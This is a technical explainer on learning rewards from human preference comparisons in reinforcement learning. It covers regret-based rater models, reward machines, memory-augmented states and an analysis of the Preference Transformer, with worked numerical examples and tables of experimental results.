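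Exact advantages make learning easier, because the agent finds out immediately whether an action was a mistake. In tests on 100 simulated grids, Q-learning improved faster with learned advantages as rewards than with the true rewards. Choosing the action with the highest learned advantage worked even better and required no reinforcement learning. These results may explain why methods based on partial return often work well even though they describe raters badly.

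However, learned advantages are never exact, and comparisons between segments of equal length can't show whether every step's advantage is too high or too low by the same amount. Take the robot that loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal. A step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. If we add 1.5 to both, they fit the raters' answers equally well, but a step away followed by a step back now earns −0.5 + 1.5 = 1 in total. A robot that treats these numbers as rewards will go back and forth forever. If the numbers are too low instead, an agent may end a run early when it should have kept going.

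Knox and colleagues reduced the problem by including segments that continue after the run has ended, with a score of 0 for each extra step. The extra steps give the learner a fixed point of comparison. The change brought the highest learned advantage in each state closer to 0 and greatly improved the results of treating advantages as rewards, although some bias remained. All the preferences came from a program that followed the regret model, so these experiments don't show how often the problem arises with human raters.

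Advantages also depend on the environment. If a road closes, the best route may change, and a step that used to have an advantage of 0 may become a mistake. The rater's underlying reward would still apply, but the learned advantages would be out of date.

### Contrastive Preference Learning

Hejna and colleagues use the regret model to learn a policy directly, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. They start from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent gets a bonus for keeping its behaviour varied. A number α sets the size of the bonus. In this setting, the best policy π\* and the optimal advantage determine each other:

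A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a | s),

where π\*(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. Contrastive Preference Learning replaces the advantages in the regret model with these log-probabilities. A segment's score is then

S = the sum of γᵗ α log π(a | s) over its steps,

where t counts the steps and γ is the discount factor. If S⁺ is the score of the preferred segment and S⁻ the score of the other, the loss for one comparison is

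−log [exp(S⁺) / (exp(S⁺) + exp(S⁻))].

For example, suppose α and γ are both 1. The policy gives the two actions in the preferred clip probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and the two actions in the other clip probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5. Each clip's exponentiated score is the product of its action probabilities, which is 0.4 for the preferred clip and 0.2 for the other. The model predicts a 67% chance that the rater prefers the first clip, and the loss is 0.41. Training reduces the loss by making the actions in preferred clips more likely relative to those in rejected clips.

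Because the probabilities of all the actions in a state must add to 1, their scores can't all rise by the same amount. This removes the ambiguity that could send the robot back and forth. Hejna and colleagues prove that with unlimited answers from raters who follow the regret model, the method recovers the optimal policy. With limited data, many policies can fit the answers equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has rated, so the method adds a loss term that favours actions in the dataset.

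Hejna and colleagues tested the method on MetaWorld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, with policies that worked from camera images. It matched earlier methods based on reinforcement learning, ran 1.6 times as fast and used a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per segment, it beat them on five of six tasks. These results show that the method trains good policies, but not whether people judge by regret.

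Marklund and Van Roy's later objection applies here too. If a rater wrongly thinks the grid wraps around, a policy trained to agree with the rater's judgements of good decisions will learn to walk into the wall.

The method doesn't give a memoryless policy any memory, so such a policy fits the shelf rater's answers no better than step rewards do. But the loss also works if the policy's input includes the history. When α is 1, a policy that uses the history to return each item with a probability of 73% reproduces the shelf rater's answers exactly. Always choosing that policy's most likely action returns every item correctly.

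### Changing how raters judge

Researchers can try to change how raters judge to fit a preference model, instead of changing the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues report five such experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, mostly with the delivery game. They tried to steer some people towards judging by partial return and others towards judging by regret, and compared both groups with people they had not tried to steer.

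In one experiment, the screen showed each clip's partial return or regret. In another, people learned to calculate one of these numbers and practised using it. A follow-up trained people on the delivery game, then asked them to rate a spaceship game with different rewards. The last two experiments changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

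One of the question experiments added tunnels that send the van to a random place, so a good decision can lead to a bad outcome, or a bad decision to a good one. The researchers therefore also tested a score called change in expected return, which is the partial return plus V\*(end) minus V\*(start). This score equals negative regret when nothing is random, but unlike regret, it gives credit for good luck. The question for this score was "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

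The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the score the researchers were aiming for.

| What changed | Intended score | Control group | Steered group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score displayed | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Score displayed | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training on another game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
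| Training on another game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Question, with random tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Question, with random tunnels | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Displaying a score or training people to use it had large effects, except when people trained to use regret moved to the spaceship game. Asking about immediate outcomes raised agreement with partial return by about 10 percentage points. Asking about decision-making didn't raise agreement with regret in either game. (The paper's summary table marks the regret question in the ordinary game as an improvement in accuracy, but its detailed results show this small fall.)

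In the control groups, where no one was steered, regret matched people's answers better than partial return did in all four experiments without random tunnels, by 7 to 15 percentage points. People also found judging by regret more natural. On a scale from 1 to 7, those trained on regret rated how often they agreed with the rule at 6.3 on average, compared with 4.2 for those trained on partial return. In the spaceship experiment, however, people trained on regret found it harder to concentrate and felt less able to work out the score.

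Training raters to follow a preference model doesn't guarantee better learned rewards. Training them to judge by partial return made their answers fit that model much better, but the rewards learned from those answers often led to poor driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the model's identifiability problems. Training raters to judge by regret improved the learned rewards, even in the spaceship game, where the training had not measurably changed how well their answers fit the regret model.

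The first experiment had about 40 people per group, but the others had only 9 or 10. The researchers treated each answer as a separate observation in their significance tests, although each person gave about 50, so the tests probably overstate the certainty of the results. The researchers also excluded many people who failed attention or comprehension checks. In the first training experiment, they excluded 1 of the 11 people trained on regret but 9 of 19 in each of the other two groups, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

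### Telling looking ahead from remembering

Raters could prefer clips that end well because they are looking ahead or because they give extra weight to the last moment. A rater of the second kind might sum the rewards in a clip and add a bonus that depends on how the final state feels to them. This score has the same form as the bootstrapped return, with the bonus in place of V(end), so a model could fit either rater's preferences perfectly without distinguishing between the two explanations.

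The two raters would respond differently if researchers changed what comes after the clip but not the clip itself. For example, researchers could show the same clip of a van on two maps, one of which has a road closed just beyond where the clip ends. A rater who looks ahead should like the clip less on that map, but one who judges only how the clip felt should not. Telling raters that the run is over would be a worse test, because besides removing the future, it may make the last moment feel more like an ending, which seemed to matter in Fredrickson's study of new acquaintances.

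Researchers could also change the order of events. Suppose a van starts at a crossroads and drives round two loops, one ending with a coin and the other with a roadblock. Two clips show the loops in opposite orders. Coins in the delivery game stay in place after the van collects them, so both clips contain the same states and actions. They also start and end in the same place. Partial return, regret and bootstrapped return therefore predict that raters will split evenly between the clips if rewards are undiscounted. A rater who gives extra weight to the ending will prefer the clip that finishes with the coin.

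The earlier test of memorylessness, which changes the beginning of the clips but keeps the continuations, provides a third comparison.

| Test | Rater who looks ahead | Rater who follows the peak-end rule | Shelf rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a road beyond the end of the clip | Answer can change | No change | No change |
| Reverse the order of two loops | No preference | Prefers the better ending | No preference |
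| Change the beginning but keep the continuations | No change | Answer can change | Answer reverses |

The predictions for the rater who looks ahead assume that the state includes everything that affects the future. If the van has used most of its fuel and the state omits the fuel level, this rater also needs to remember the earlier part of the run. The rater's answers will then seem to depend on history to a learner that sees only the position, even if the rater's goal is a plain step reward.

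The delivery experiments come closest to the first test. They show that a van's prospects affect people's choices when the difference in partial return is fixed. But Knox and colleagues combined the values of the start and end states into one number, so the result doesn't separate concern for the future from extra weight on the ending. Most of the later experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used pairs of clips with the same start, which leaves only the difference between the endings. Marklund and Van Roy used pairs with the same end, which would help isolate the effect of earlier events, but their raters were simulated. None of these experiments changed the map beyond a clip while keeping the clip fixed, or compared the same events in a different order.

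## How can adding memory to the state make rewards Markovian again?

If a rater's answer reverses when only the beginning of a clip changes, the learner needs some record of that beginning. The oldest remedy is to add this record to the state and leave the learning algorithm unchanged. In *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (1997), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove develop an idea they published a year earlier. They expand each state to record everything about the past that affects the reward, then solve the expanded problem with standard methods. The environment's state together with this record is called the augmented state.

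Thiébaux and colleagues define when an expanded problem is equivalent to the original. Every expanded state must correspond to one original state and offer the same actions, with the same transition probabilities. The rewards must also be the same along every possible run. A memoryless policy for the expanded problem is then a history-dependent policy for the original, with the same value.

The added memory has to determine the reward, and the agent has to be able to update it without going back over the whole history. Suppose a person wants an item delivered exactly two steps after asking for it. One bit, "there was a request two steps ago", is enough to determine the reward, but the agent can't work out that bit's next value from the bit alone. Adding a second bit, "there was a request one step ago", makes the update possible. At each step, the first bit copies the second bit's old value,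 and the second bit records whether there is a request now.

Bacchus and colleagues automate this construction. A designer describes the rewarded behaviour in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "previously", "once" and "since". The method then derives yes/no variables that determine the reward and can be updated at each step.

### Reward machines

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the record a form that is easy to draw and program. A reward machine has a finite set U of memory states, including a starting state u₀, and a set of terminal states. A labelling function L turns each step in the environment into a set of events, such as "put on A". The rule δᵤ gives the next memory state from the current one and the latest events, and the rule δᵣ gives the reward. In the simplest version, the reward also depends only on the memory state and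 the events.

The shelf example needs this machine:

| Memory state | Event | Next memory state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Item received from A | From A | 0 |
| Start | Item received from B | From B | 0 |
| From A | Put on A | Finished | 1 |
| From A | Put on B | Finished | 0 |
| From B | Put on A | Finished | 0 |
| From B | Put on B | Finished | 1 |

The agent learns in the product of the environment and the machine, where each state is a pair (s, u). When it takes action a, the environment moves to s′ with its usual probability, and the memory moves to u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)). The corridor becomes two states, as it did when the state recorded the shelf of origin. Putting the item on A is worth 1 in (corridor, from A) and 0 in (corridor, from B), so the reward for that action is again fixed in each state, as the Bellman equation requires.

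An agent that knows the machine's rules can also learn more from each experience. Suppose a robot puts an item from A on shelf A and earns 1. It can use the rules to work out that the same movement would have earned 0 if the item had come from B, and update its value estimates for both cases. It can therefore learn how to handle items from B before it receives one. This works because the shelf of origin affects the reward but not how the robot moves. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) studies the reverse case, where the reward is Markovian but the effects of actions depend on history, as with the door that jams after a start at A. It uses a finite memory to predict those effects.

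A reward machine can count only up to a fixed limit. To check that a shelf holds exactly three items, it needs five memory states, for zero, one, two, three and more than three. To check that two shelves hold equal numbers of items, it has to store the difference between them, which can grow without limit if the run has no maximum length. If the robot handles at most ten items, the difference has only 21 possible values, from −10 to 10, so a reward machine can store it.

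*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a common alternative, which adds a window of recent states to the current one. A window of two positions would be enough for the shelf example if the robot always passed straight through the corridor, but if the robot stopped there to wait, the window would no longer show which shelf it came from. The paper's own method adds clock variables, which suit requirements with real time limits, such as a pill every eight hours.

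All these records depend on detecting events correctly. If a sensor misreads the shelf of origin one time in ten, each error stays in memory until the end of the run, so a robot that follows its memory perfectly still puts one item in ten on the wrong shelf. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) deals with learning and running reward machines under such conditions.

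### Remembering a peak

Memory can also make a peak-end judgement Markovian. Let x be how good or bad the current moment feels to the rater, and let m be the value of x at the most intense moment so far. At each step, m changes to x if x is more intense and otherwise stays the same. The reward is 0 until the last step, when it is (m + x) / 2.

In the earlier example of a peak-end rater, the better continuation depended on what came before. The running peak contains the missing information:

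| Moments in the run | Peak after the first moment | Peak at the end | Reward at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8, then −6 and 0 | −8 | −8 | −4 |
| −8, then −2 and −2 | −8 | −8 | −5 |
| 0, then −6 and 0 | 0 | −6 | −3 |
| 0, then −2 and −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

An agent that sees the running peak can pick the better continuation in both cases.

Storing the peak takes 11 states if feelings are whole numbers from −10 to 0. If feelings can take any value, a finite reward machine can't store the peak exactly, but a neural network can receive it as an extra input. The state must also indicate which step is the last, so it needs a clock if the run has a time limit. If the rater takes a plain average over runs of different lengths, the state must include the total so far and the number of steps.

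The designer still has to know or learn how each moment feels to the rater. The construction also works as well for Ben's mistaken peak-end answers as for Ana's considered ones.

### How quickly the memory grows

Suppose a rater wants a robot to complete k different jobs and rewards it only when all are done. If the jobs have a fixed order, the memory only has to count the jobs completed so far, which takes k + 1 memory states. If the robot may do them in any order, the memory has to track which jobs are done, which takes 2ᵏ states.

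| Number of jobs | Memory states, fixed order | Memory states, any order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 |

Adding memory multiplies the number of states by these amounts. With 100 positions and ten jobs, there are 1,100 augmented states if the order of the jobs is fixed and 102,400 if it isn't. A learner that estimates a separate reward for each augmented state would also need far more answers from raters.

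What matters is how many distinctions the reward requires, and a long history may require few. Take the earlier rater who counts a day as a success only if the robot returns all ten of its items. Recording where every item came from would take 1,024 combinations. But the robot carries one item at a time, and after one mistake nothing else matters. Three memory states are enough while it is carrying an item: no mistakes so far and an item from A, no mistakes so far and an item from B, and at least one mistake. (This assumes that the state already shows when the day ends.)

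Finding the smallest record also takes computation. The original 1996 method produces the smallest possible expanded problem, but it has to list every state explicitly. The 1997 version adds yes/no variables to a compact description of the problem, without trying to minimize their number. Adding n variables creates up to 2ⁿ combinations, but the planner never lists them, and it can ignore a variable where it doesn't matter. For example, if bad weather makes a delivery too risky to attempt, the planner can ignore how long ago the customer ordered. Thiébaux and colleagues compromise by creating expanded states only as their search reaches them.

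### Learning the rewards when the memory is known

A designer may know which events matter without knowing how much each should be worth. Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, separate the two. RLAF stands for reinforcement learning from automaton feedback. An automaton here is a finite set of memory states with rules for moving between them, like a reward machine without the rewards. In this method the automaton takes the place of the human rater and ranks pairs of trajectories. Its basic score for a trajectory is

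score = w₁ × (subgoals completed in the right order) − w₂ × (distance to the next subgoal),

with w₁ much larger than w₂. If w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 1, a run that completes two subgoals and ends 6 squares from the next scores 14. A run that completes one subgoal and ends 1 square from the next scores 9, so the first run wins. The learner sees only which run won, not the scores.

The learner then fits a step reward r(s, q, a), where q is the automaton's memory state. For each pair, the loss is

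max(0, margin − (predicted return of the winner − predicted return of the loser)).

With a margin of 1 and predicted returns of 3 for the preferred trajectory and 2.6 for the other, the loss is 0.6. It reaches 0 once the preferred trajectory's return is higher by at least the margin. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy that takes both the environment state s and the automaton state q as input. In the static version, the reward model learns once from random behaviour. In the dynamic version, the improved policy produces new trajectories, the automaton ranks them, and the process repeats.

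Alinejad and colleagues tested the method on six tasks that each required completing subgoals in a particular order. In one, the agent gathered wood, stone and iron to make a sword. Another was a simulated warehouse job with 12 numbers in the state. After enough training, the dynamic version earned reward most efficiently in two of the four main grid worlds. In the other two, both versions were competitive and often beat the alternatives, which included a hand-written reward and a reward machine. Both versions beat every alternative on the warehouse task and on a task with a car in hilly terrain.

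The comparison was slightly uneven. The reward machine gave a reward of 1 for each advance and a penalty of 0.1 per step, neither of which depended on the distance to the next subgoal. The automaton's rankings did include that distance, so some of the advantage may come from the extra information rather than from learning through preferences.

The paper also proves that the method finds a nearly optimal policy, but the proof relies heavily on the assumption that the learned return is close to the true one on most trajectories. Training on rankings doesn't guarantee this, because a ranking doesn't specify how far apart the trajectories are in value.

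These experiments show that a reward model with the right memory can learn a history-dependent task from comparisons. However, the comparisons came from an automaton that already contained a full description of the task, not from people. A human rater could replace the automaton without changing the rest of the method.

### Learning the machine itself

Sometimes nobody knows in advance which memory states the rater's judgements require. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) surveys methods that infer them from recorded runs, for example by local search or integer programming. Other methods infer them from the behaviour of an agent that already performs the task. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) does this without access to the rewards or the memory states. *Active Reward Machine Inference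 From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) also needs no event labels, and lets the learner request longer versions of chosen trajectories.

The closest method to ordinary preference learning is REMAP, which Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023) present in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*. The learner asks a teacher which of two event sequences is better, or whether they are equally good. It gives each sequence an unknown value and merges the unknowns when the teacher calls two sequences equal. In the shelf example, two unknowns remain, a low value x and a high value y. The learner arranges them in a table of beginnings and continuations:

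| Beginning | Nothing more | Put on A | Put on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item from A | x | y | x |
| Item from B | x | x | y |

Beginnings with identical rows share a memory state. With only the "nothing more" column, the two beginnings have identical rows. Once the learner adds a column for the continuation "put on A", their rows differ, so it splits them into two memory states. The algorithm applies the earlier test of memorylessness by comparing the same continuations after different beginnings.

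When the table is complete, the learner builds the smallest machine that fits it and shows it to the teacher, who either accepts it or gives a sequence to which the machine assigns the wrong value, along with the correct value. The learner adds this sequence to the table and continues. Hsiung and colleagues prove that the process ends with the smallest correct machine. If that machine has n memory states and v possible values, the learner proposes at most n + v − 1 machines. The shelf task needs five memory states in this format (start, from A, from B, returned correctly, and anything else) and two values, so the limit is six proposals. The number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of n.

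Asking a rater to check a whole machine is odd, so the paper also lets the teacher test each proposal on random sequences. The machine mainly has to remember one bit, but to be 95% sure that the final version misjudges at most 5% of sequences, the teacher would have to check 74 sequences for the first proposal and up to 654 in total over six proposals.

Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on 14 tasks, such as fetching coffee and mail or collecting materials in the right order. The version with exact checks always found the correct machine. With random checks, the chance of success approached 100% as each check used more sequences.

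The teacher in these tests was a program that never contradicted itself. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the shelf rater gives the wrong answer 27% of the time when comparing a correct return with an incorrect one. A single wrong "equally good" answer could merge two different values. The teacher also compares sequences by the machine's final output, which equals the total reward in the shelf example but not in tasks that give rewards along the way. Applying the method to people would require a version that tolerates errors and handles total rewards.

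### Learning memory from whole-run scores

Early and colleagues assume even less. Nobody tells their learner what the events or memory states are, and it gets one number per trajectory. The hidden memory h works as described earlier, with δ as its update rule, and the trajectory's score is

G = the sum of R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁) over all steps, where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ).

The learner has to estimate R, δ and the starting value of h together by minimising the squared difference between the predicted and actual scores.

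Early and colleagues treat this as multiple instance learning, in which items come in bags and only the bags have labels. Here each trajectory is a bag, its steps are the items, and its score is the label. The simplest methods ignore order and assume that items contribute independently, which would bring back the additive model. Early and colleagues instead use a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads the steps in order and carries a list of numbers forward. At each step, learned gates control how much of the list to keep and how much to replace. They prefer this to attention-based networks, such as the one in the Preference Transformer, because an LSTM has an explicit memory that corresponds to h.

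They compared four designs:

- **No memory.** The network predicts a reward from each step alone and adds up the results.
- **One prediction per run.** An LSTM reads the whole run and predicts its total score from the final memory. To get a step reward afterwards, the researchers subtract the score predicted just before the step from the score predicted just after it.
- **One prediction per step.** An LSTM predicts a reward from its memory at every step, and training adjusts these rewards so that their sum matches the score.
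- **One prediction per step, with a direct connection.** The reward also depends directly on the current state and action, so the memory can specialise in the past.

The researchers used five tasks, including the key and timed-treasure tasks described earlier.

| Task | What earns reward | What the memory has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | Being in the treasure zone, but only after step 50 (before that it costs a point per step) | The number of steps so far |
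| Moving | Being in a treasure zone that slides left and right | The zone's position and direction |
| Key | Being in the treasure zone after visiting a key | Whether the agent has the key |
| Charger | Being in the treasure zone, with more reward per step for a higher charge | The charge so far |
| Lunar Lander | Landing, staying on the pad for 50 steps, then taking off and hovering | The number of steps on the pad |

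In Charger, the policy needs the memory as much as the reward model does, because an agent that sees only its position can't tell when to leave the charging zone. The charge rises by 0.02 for each step there, up to 1, and a run lasts 100 steps. If travelling takes 20 steps, the agent does best to charge for 40 steps and spend the other 40 in the treasure zone, earning 0.8 × 40 = 32. Charging fully would take 50 steps, leaving 30 in the treasure zone and earning 30.

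On Key, the four designs had these mean squared errors:

| Design | Error in predicted total | Error in predicted step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| One prediction per run | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| One prediction per step | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| One prediction per step, with a direct connection | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The design that predicts total rewards best is barely better at predicting step rewards than a model with no memory, probably because it is never trained on them. A reward model can therefore predict raters' verdicts well and still give an agent poor guidance at individual steps. The direct connection gave the best average results across the tasks.

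Once trained, the LSTM sits between the agent and the environment. After each step, it updates its memory, computes a reward for the agent, and adds the memory to the state that the agent sees. In the shelf example, the network would supply both the reward for a correct return and the record of where the item came from.

Agents trained with the direct-connection model came closest in performance to agents that received the true reward and the true memory. On Timer and Lunar Lander they outperformed those agents, which suggests that the learned memory was easier to use than the true one. On Lunar Lander, agents learned to land with all three LSTM designs, but only those using the direct connection reliably learned to take off again and hover.

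Early and colleagues limited the memory to two numbers so that they could plot it. In the Key task, the plot showed separate clusters for having and not having the key. The clusters were further divided by the agent's starting position, which doesn't affect the reward, so the memory contained unnecessary information as well as the necessary bit. They also ran hand-written test routes through the models and checked that the memory changed when it should. A designer could use the same check on a real rater's model if the memory is small enough to read.

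The experiments gave the learner several advantages it wouldn't have when learning from people. The researchers already knew that a memory of two numbers was enough. They used thousands of trajectories per task and limited how many could have the same kind of outcome, to ensure variety. A program scored every trajectory exactly, while people usually find it easier to compare trajectories than to score them, and they label far fewer.

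The earlier test with swapped labels covers only part of this gap. Random swaps imitate careless raters, but not raters who all overlook the same early event or all give extra weight to the ending. A network with memory could learn such a shared error as if it were part of the task.

### Raters whose state is only partly observed

The rater's memory may include reactions that nobody else can see. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024) study this case mathematically in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*. In their example, a person reads a text as a language model writes it and may become amused, frustrated or more confident that the text makes sense. The reward at each step depends on the visible state, the action and the person's internal state. The learner sees neither the internal states nor the reward, only feedback such as "good" or "bad", whose probability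 depends on the reward.

When a rater's internal state is partly random, the agent needs only the expected reward for each history of visible events, not the state itself. Suppose a spill annoys a rater 70% of the time, and an annoyed rater gives a reward of 0 while a calm one gives 1. The expected reward after a spill is then 0.3. Kausik and colleagues prove that averaging over internal states in this way gives every history-dependent policy its correct value.

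Learning regret is the total value a method loses while learning, compared with always following the best policy. A learner restricted to memoryless policies can keep losing the same amount on every run, however much experience it gains. In the shelf example, it loses 0.5 per run, or 500 over 1,000 runs. A good method's regret grows only with the square root of the number of runs, so its average loss per run halves each time the number of runs quadruples.

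Using the entire history as the state would make any such reward Markovian, but it is wasteful. With 10 positions, 4 actions and 20 steps, there can be about 10³² histories. But the environment has only 40 combinations of position and action, and the rater's mood doesn't affect what the actions do. Kausik and colleagues therefore learn the environment in the ordinary way and use the history only for the reward. Learning the environment is then no longer exponentially hard. How hard the reward is to learn depends on how complicated the rater's reactions might be, and it can still be exponentially hard.

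A combination lock with four digits and ten options for each illustrates the difficulty. If the lock clicks after every correct digit, a person needs at most 10 tries per digit, or 40 in total. If the only feedback comes at the end, they may have to try all 10,000 combinations. The paper proves that with feedback only at the end, every method's regret must grow with the square root of the number of combinations. With feedback at every digit, a method that learns values directly from the history can avoid this growth, even if the clicks are sometimes too faint to hear, but methods that learn the reward separately can't, because they treat each step's reward as a new problem.

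For tasks that build up in stages, asking raters for reactions during a run could save much more effort than a better memory model would. It would also change the raters' job, because they would be judging unfinished behaviour.

Comparisons create another problem if users have to experience both options while the system learns, because an algorithm that only tries to maximize its first option's margin over the second will pair a good policy with a terrible one. Kausik and colleagues avoid this by comparing only policies that could still be the best, given the data so far. Among those, the learner picks the pair whose difference in value is most uncertain.

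The guarantees assume that the true reward belongs to a class of functions known to the learner, and that the visible history fully determines the internal state. The second assumption holds for a rater who is annoyed because the robot spilled a drink, but not for one who arrived in a bad mood after a difficult journey to work. The robot's behaviour doesn't reveal that earlier mood, so the designer would have to measure it separately or treat its effects as noise.

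## How does the Preference Transformer score a trajectory, and is memory the reason it works?

Early and colleagues' LSTM learned what to remember from exact scores that a program gave to thousands of runs. Kim and colleagues trained a reward model with a learned memory, the Preference Transformer, on human comparisons, using at most 1,000 per task. Agents trained with this model did much better than agents trained with step rewards. The model takes the past into account, but it also differs from earlier reward models in several other ways that could explain the results.

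### From a clip to a score

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence by combining information from different positions, in proportions that it computes from the sequence itself. This mechanism is known as attention, and today's large language models use it too. The Preference Transformer scores a clip in four steps:

1. The network takes in the state and action at every step of the clip. Its first layer uses causal attention, which means that each step can draw on earlier steps but not on later ones. The output for each step is a list of numbers that summarises the clip so far.
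2. The network computes a reward for each step from that summary, so the reward can depend on history.
3. A second attention layer covers the whole clip in both directions and computes an importance weight for each step. The weights add up to 1.
4. The clip's score is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by its weight. This score replaces the partial return in the Bradley–Terry formula, and training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss.

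In the second layer, every step divides its attention among all the steps of the clip. A step's importance weight is the average share of attention it receives. Suppose a robot takes two good steps and then falls:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 (fall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from step 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Attention from step 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Attention from step 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
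| Importance weight | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Reward | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| Weight × reward | 0.2 | 0.2 | −2.4 |

The clip scores 0.2 + 0.2 − 2.4 = −2, which happens to equal its unweighted sum. The weights still matter when we compare this clip with another. In a second clip, the robot shuffles along and gets a reward of −1 at every step. That clip scores −1 whatever the weights are, so the model predicts that a rater will choose the clip with the fall only 27% of the time. The usual model compares the unweighted totals, −2 and −3, and predicts 73%.

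The reward at each step can therefore depend on earlier events, as the shelf example requires, and its weight can depend on the rest of the clip, including later events. If nearly all the weight is split equally between the most intense moment and the last one, the score approximates the peak-end rule. If the rewards don't depend on earlier events and the weights are equal, the model reduces to the standard one for clips of equal length, apart from a change of scale.

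### What the agent receives

To label each step of the agent's experience with a reward, Kim and colleagues feed the model the most recent 100 steps, about three seconds, and take the reward it computes for the last of them. Anything earlier has no effect on that reward. They leave out the importance weights, so the agent learns from a different score than the one fitted to the raters' answers.

Leaving out the weights can reverse or erase a preference. In the example above, the agent's rewards add up to −2 for the clip with the fall and −3 for the shuffling clip, so it learns to prefer the fall. In the shelf example, suppose the model gives a reward of 1 for either placement and 0 for every other step, but puts nearly all the weight on the placement when it is correct and almost none when it is wrong. Clips with a correct placement then score about 1 and clips with a wrong one about 0, which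 fits the rater's answers. But without the weights, the agent earns 1 for using either shelf. The training loss depends only on the weighted sum, so it doesn't penalize this solution.

The second gap is that the agents in Kim and colleagues' main experiments have no memory. Kim and colleagues train them with Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), an algorithm that learns from a fixed dataset of past behaviour and whose policy and value estimates depend only on the current state. In *Inverse Preference Learning*, Hejna and Sadigh (2023) call combining history-dependent rewards with memoryless learning "theoretically inconsistent". A memoryless agent couldn't solve the shelf example even with a perfect reward model.

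Kim and colleagues also tried giving the agent some history by adding the previous step's predicted reward to the state. This lowered the Preference Transformer's average score from 49.35 to 37.79 on maze tasks and from 83.72 to 76.91 on walking and hopping tasks. They suggest the scores fell because IQL's settings had been tuned for memoryless agents. A single number is also a poor record of 100 steps, so the test is weak evidence about what a better memory would do. Still, the agents did better without memory, which would be surprising if the tasks required it.

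### The original experiments

The raters were the paper's authors, who compared three-second clips. They made 100 comparisons for each medium-sized maze, 1,000 for each large maze, and 100 or 500 for each of the other tasks. Most sets took ten minutes or less, and the longest took one to two hours.

In the AntMaze tasks, a simulated ant-like robot must reach a goal in a maze. The locomotion tasks use Hopper, a one-legged robot, and Walker2d, a two-legged one. In the manipulation tasks, a robot arm lifts a cube or moves a can to a bin. The table shows averages over four tasks of each kind, with eight training runs per task. In the first two rows, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The last row shows the percentage of successful attempts.

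| Tasks | True task reward | Step rewards | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 58.79 | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 |
| Locomotion | 84.37 | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 |
| Manipulation | 78.56 | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 |

The Preference Transformer scored close to the true task reward on locomotion and well above the other learned rewards on AntMaze. Most of its lead over step rewards on locomotion came from one dataset, hopper-medium-replay, where it scored 84.54 and step rewards scored 11.56. On the other three locomotion datasets, it averaged 83.5 and step rewards averaged 79.4.

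Kim and colleagues also compared the trained ants' behaviour directly, without knowing which reward model had produced which run. They preferred the ants trained with the Preference Transformer to those trained with either alternative.

The paper's best evidence for memory comes from a different task. A Hopper learned to do double backflips from 300 comparisons, given in three rounds during training, while an agent with step rewards failed to learn them. The reward has to depend on how many times the robot has turned over since it left the ground. The policy may not need to count, because a high enough jump with enough spin will produce two turns. This was a demonstration outside the scored benchmark, and it used a larger transformer than the other experiments.

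Kim and colleagues' own answers often differed from those of a scripted rater. In one pair, the scripted rater preferred an ant that was closer to the goal but had flipped over, while the human rater preferred the other ant. In another, the scripted rater ignored that a walker was falling. Kim and colleagues conclude that tests with scripted raters can be misleading. These disagreements don't show that people were judging history, because a fall or a flip is visible in the robot's current posture and a step reward could penalize it.

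### Does memory explain the gain?

The scored tasks don't require a history-dependent reward. In AntMaze, for example, the task reward depends only on whether the ant is close enough to the goal. As Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *PrefMMT*, the ant's orientation and velocity are part of the state, so a reward for a single step can also reflect whether the ant is upright and heading the right way. The raters could still have reacted to history, because they were told to favour ants that reached the goal without wandering, and wandering is visible only over several steps. But the benchmark scores agents by the task reward, so they get no extra credit for satisfying a preference about history.

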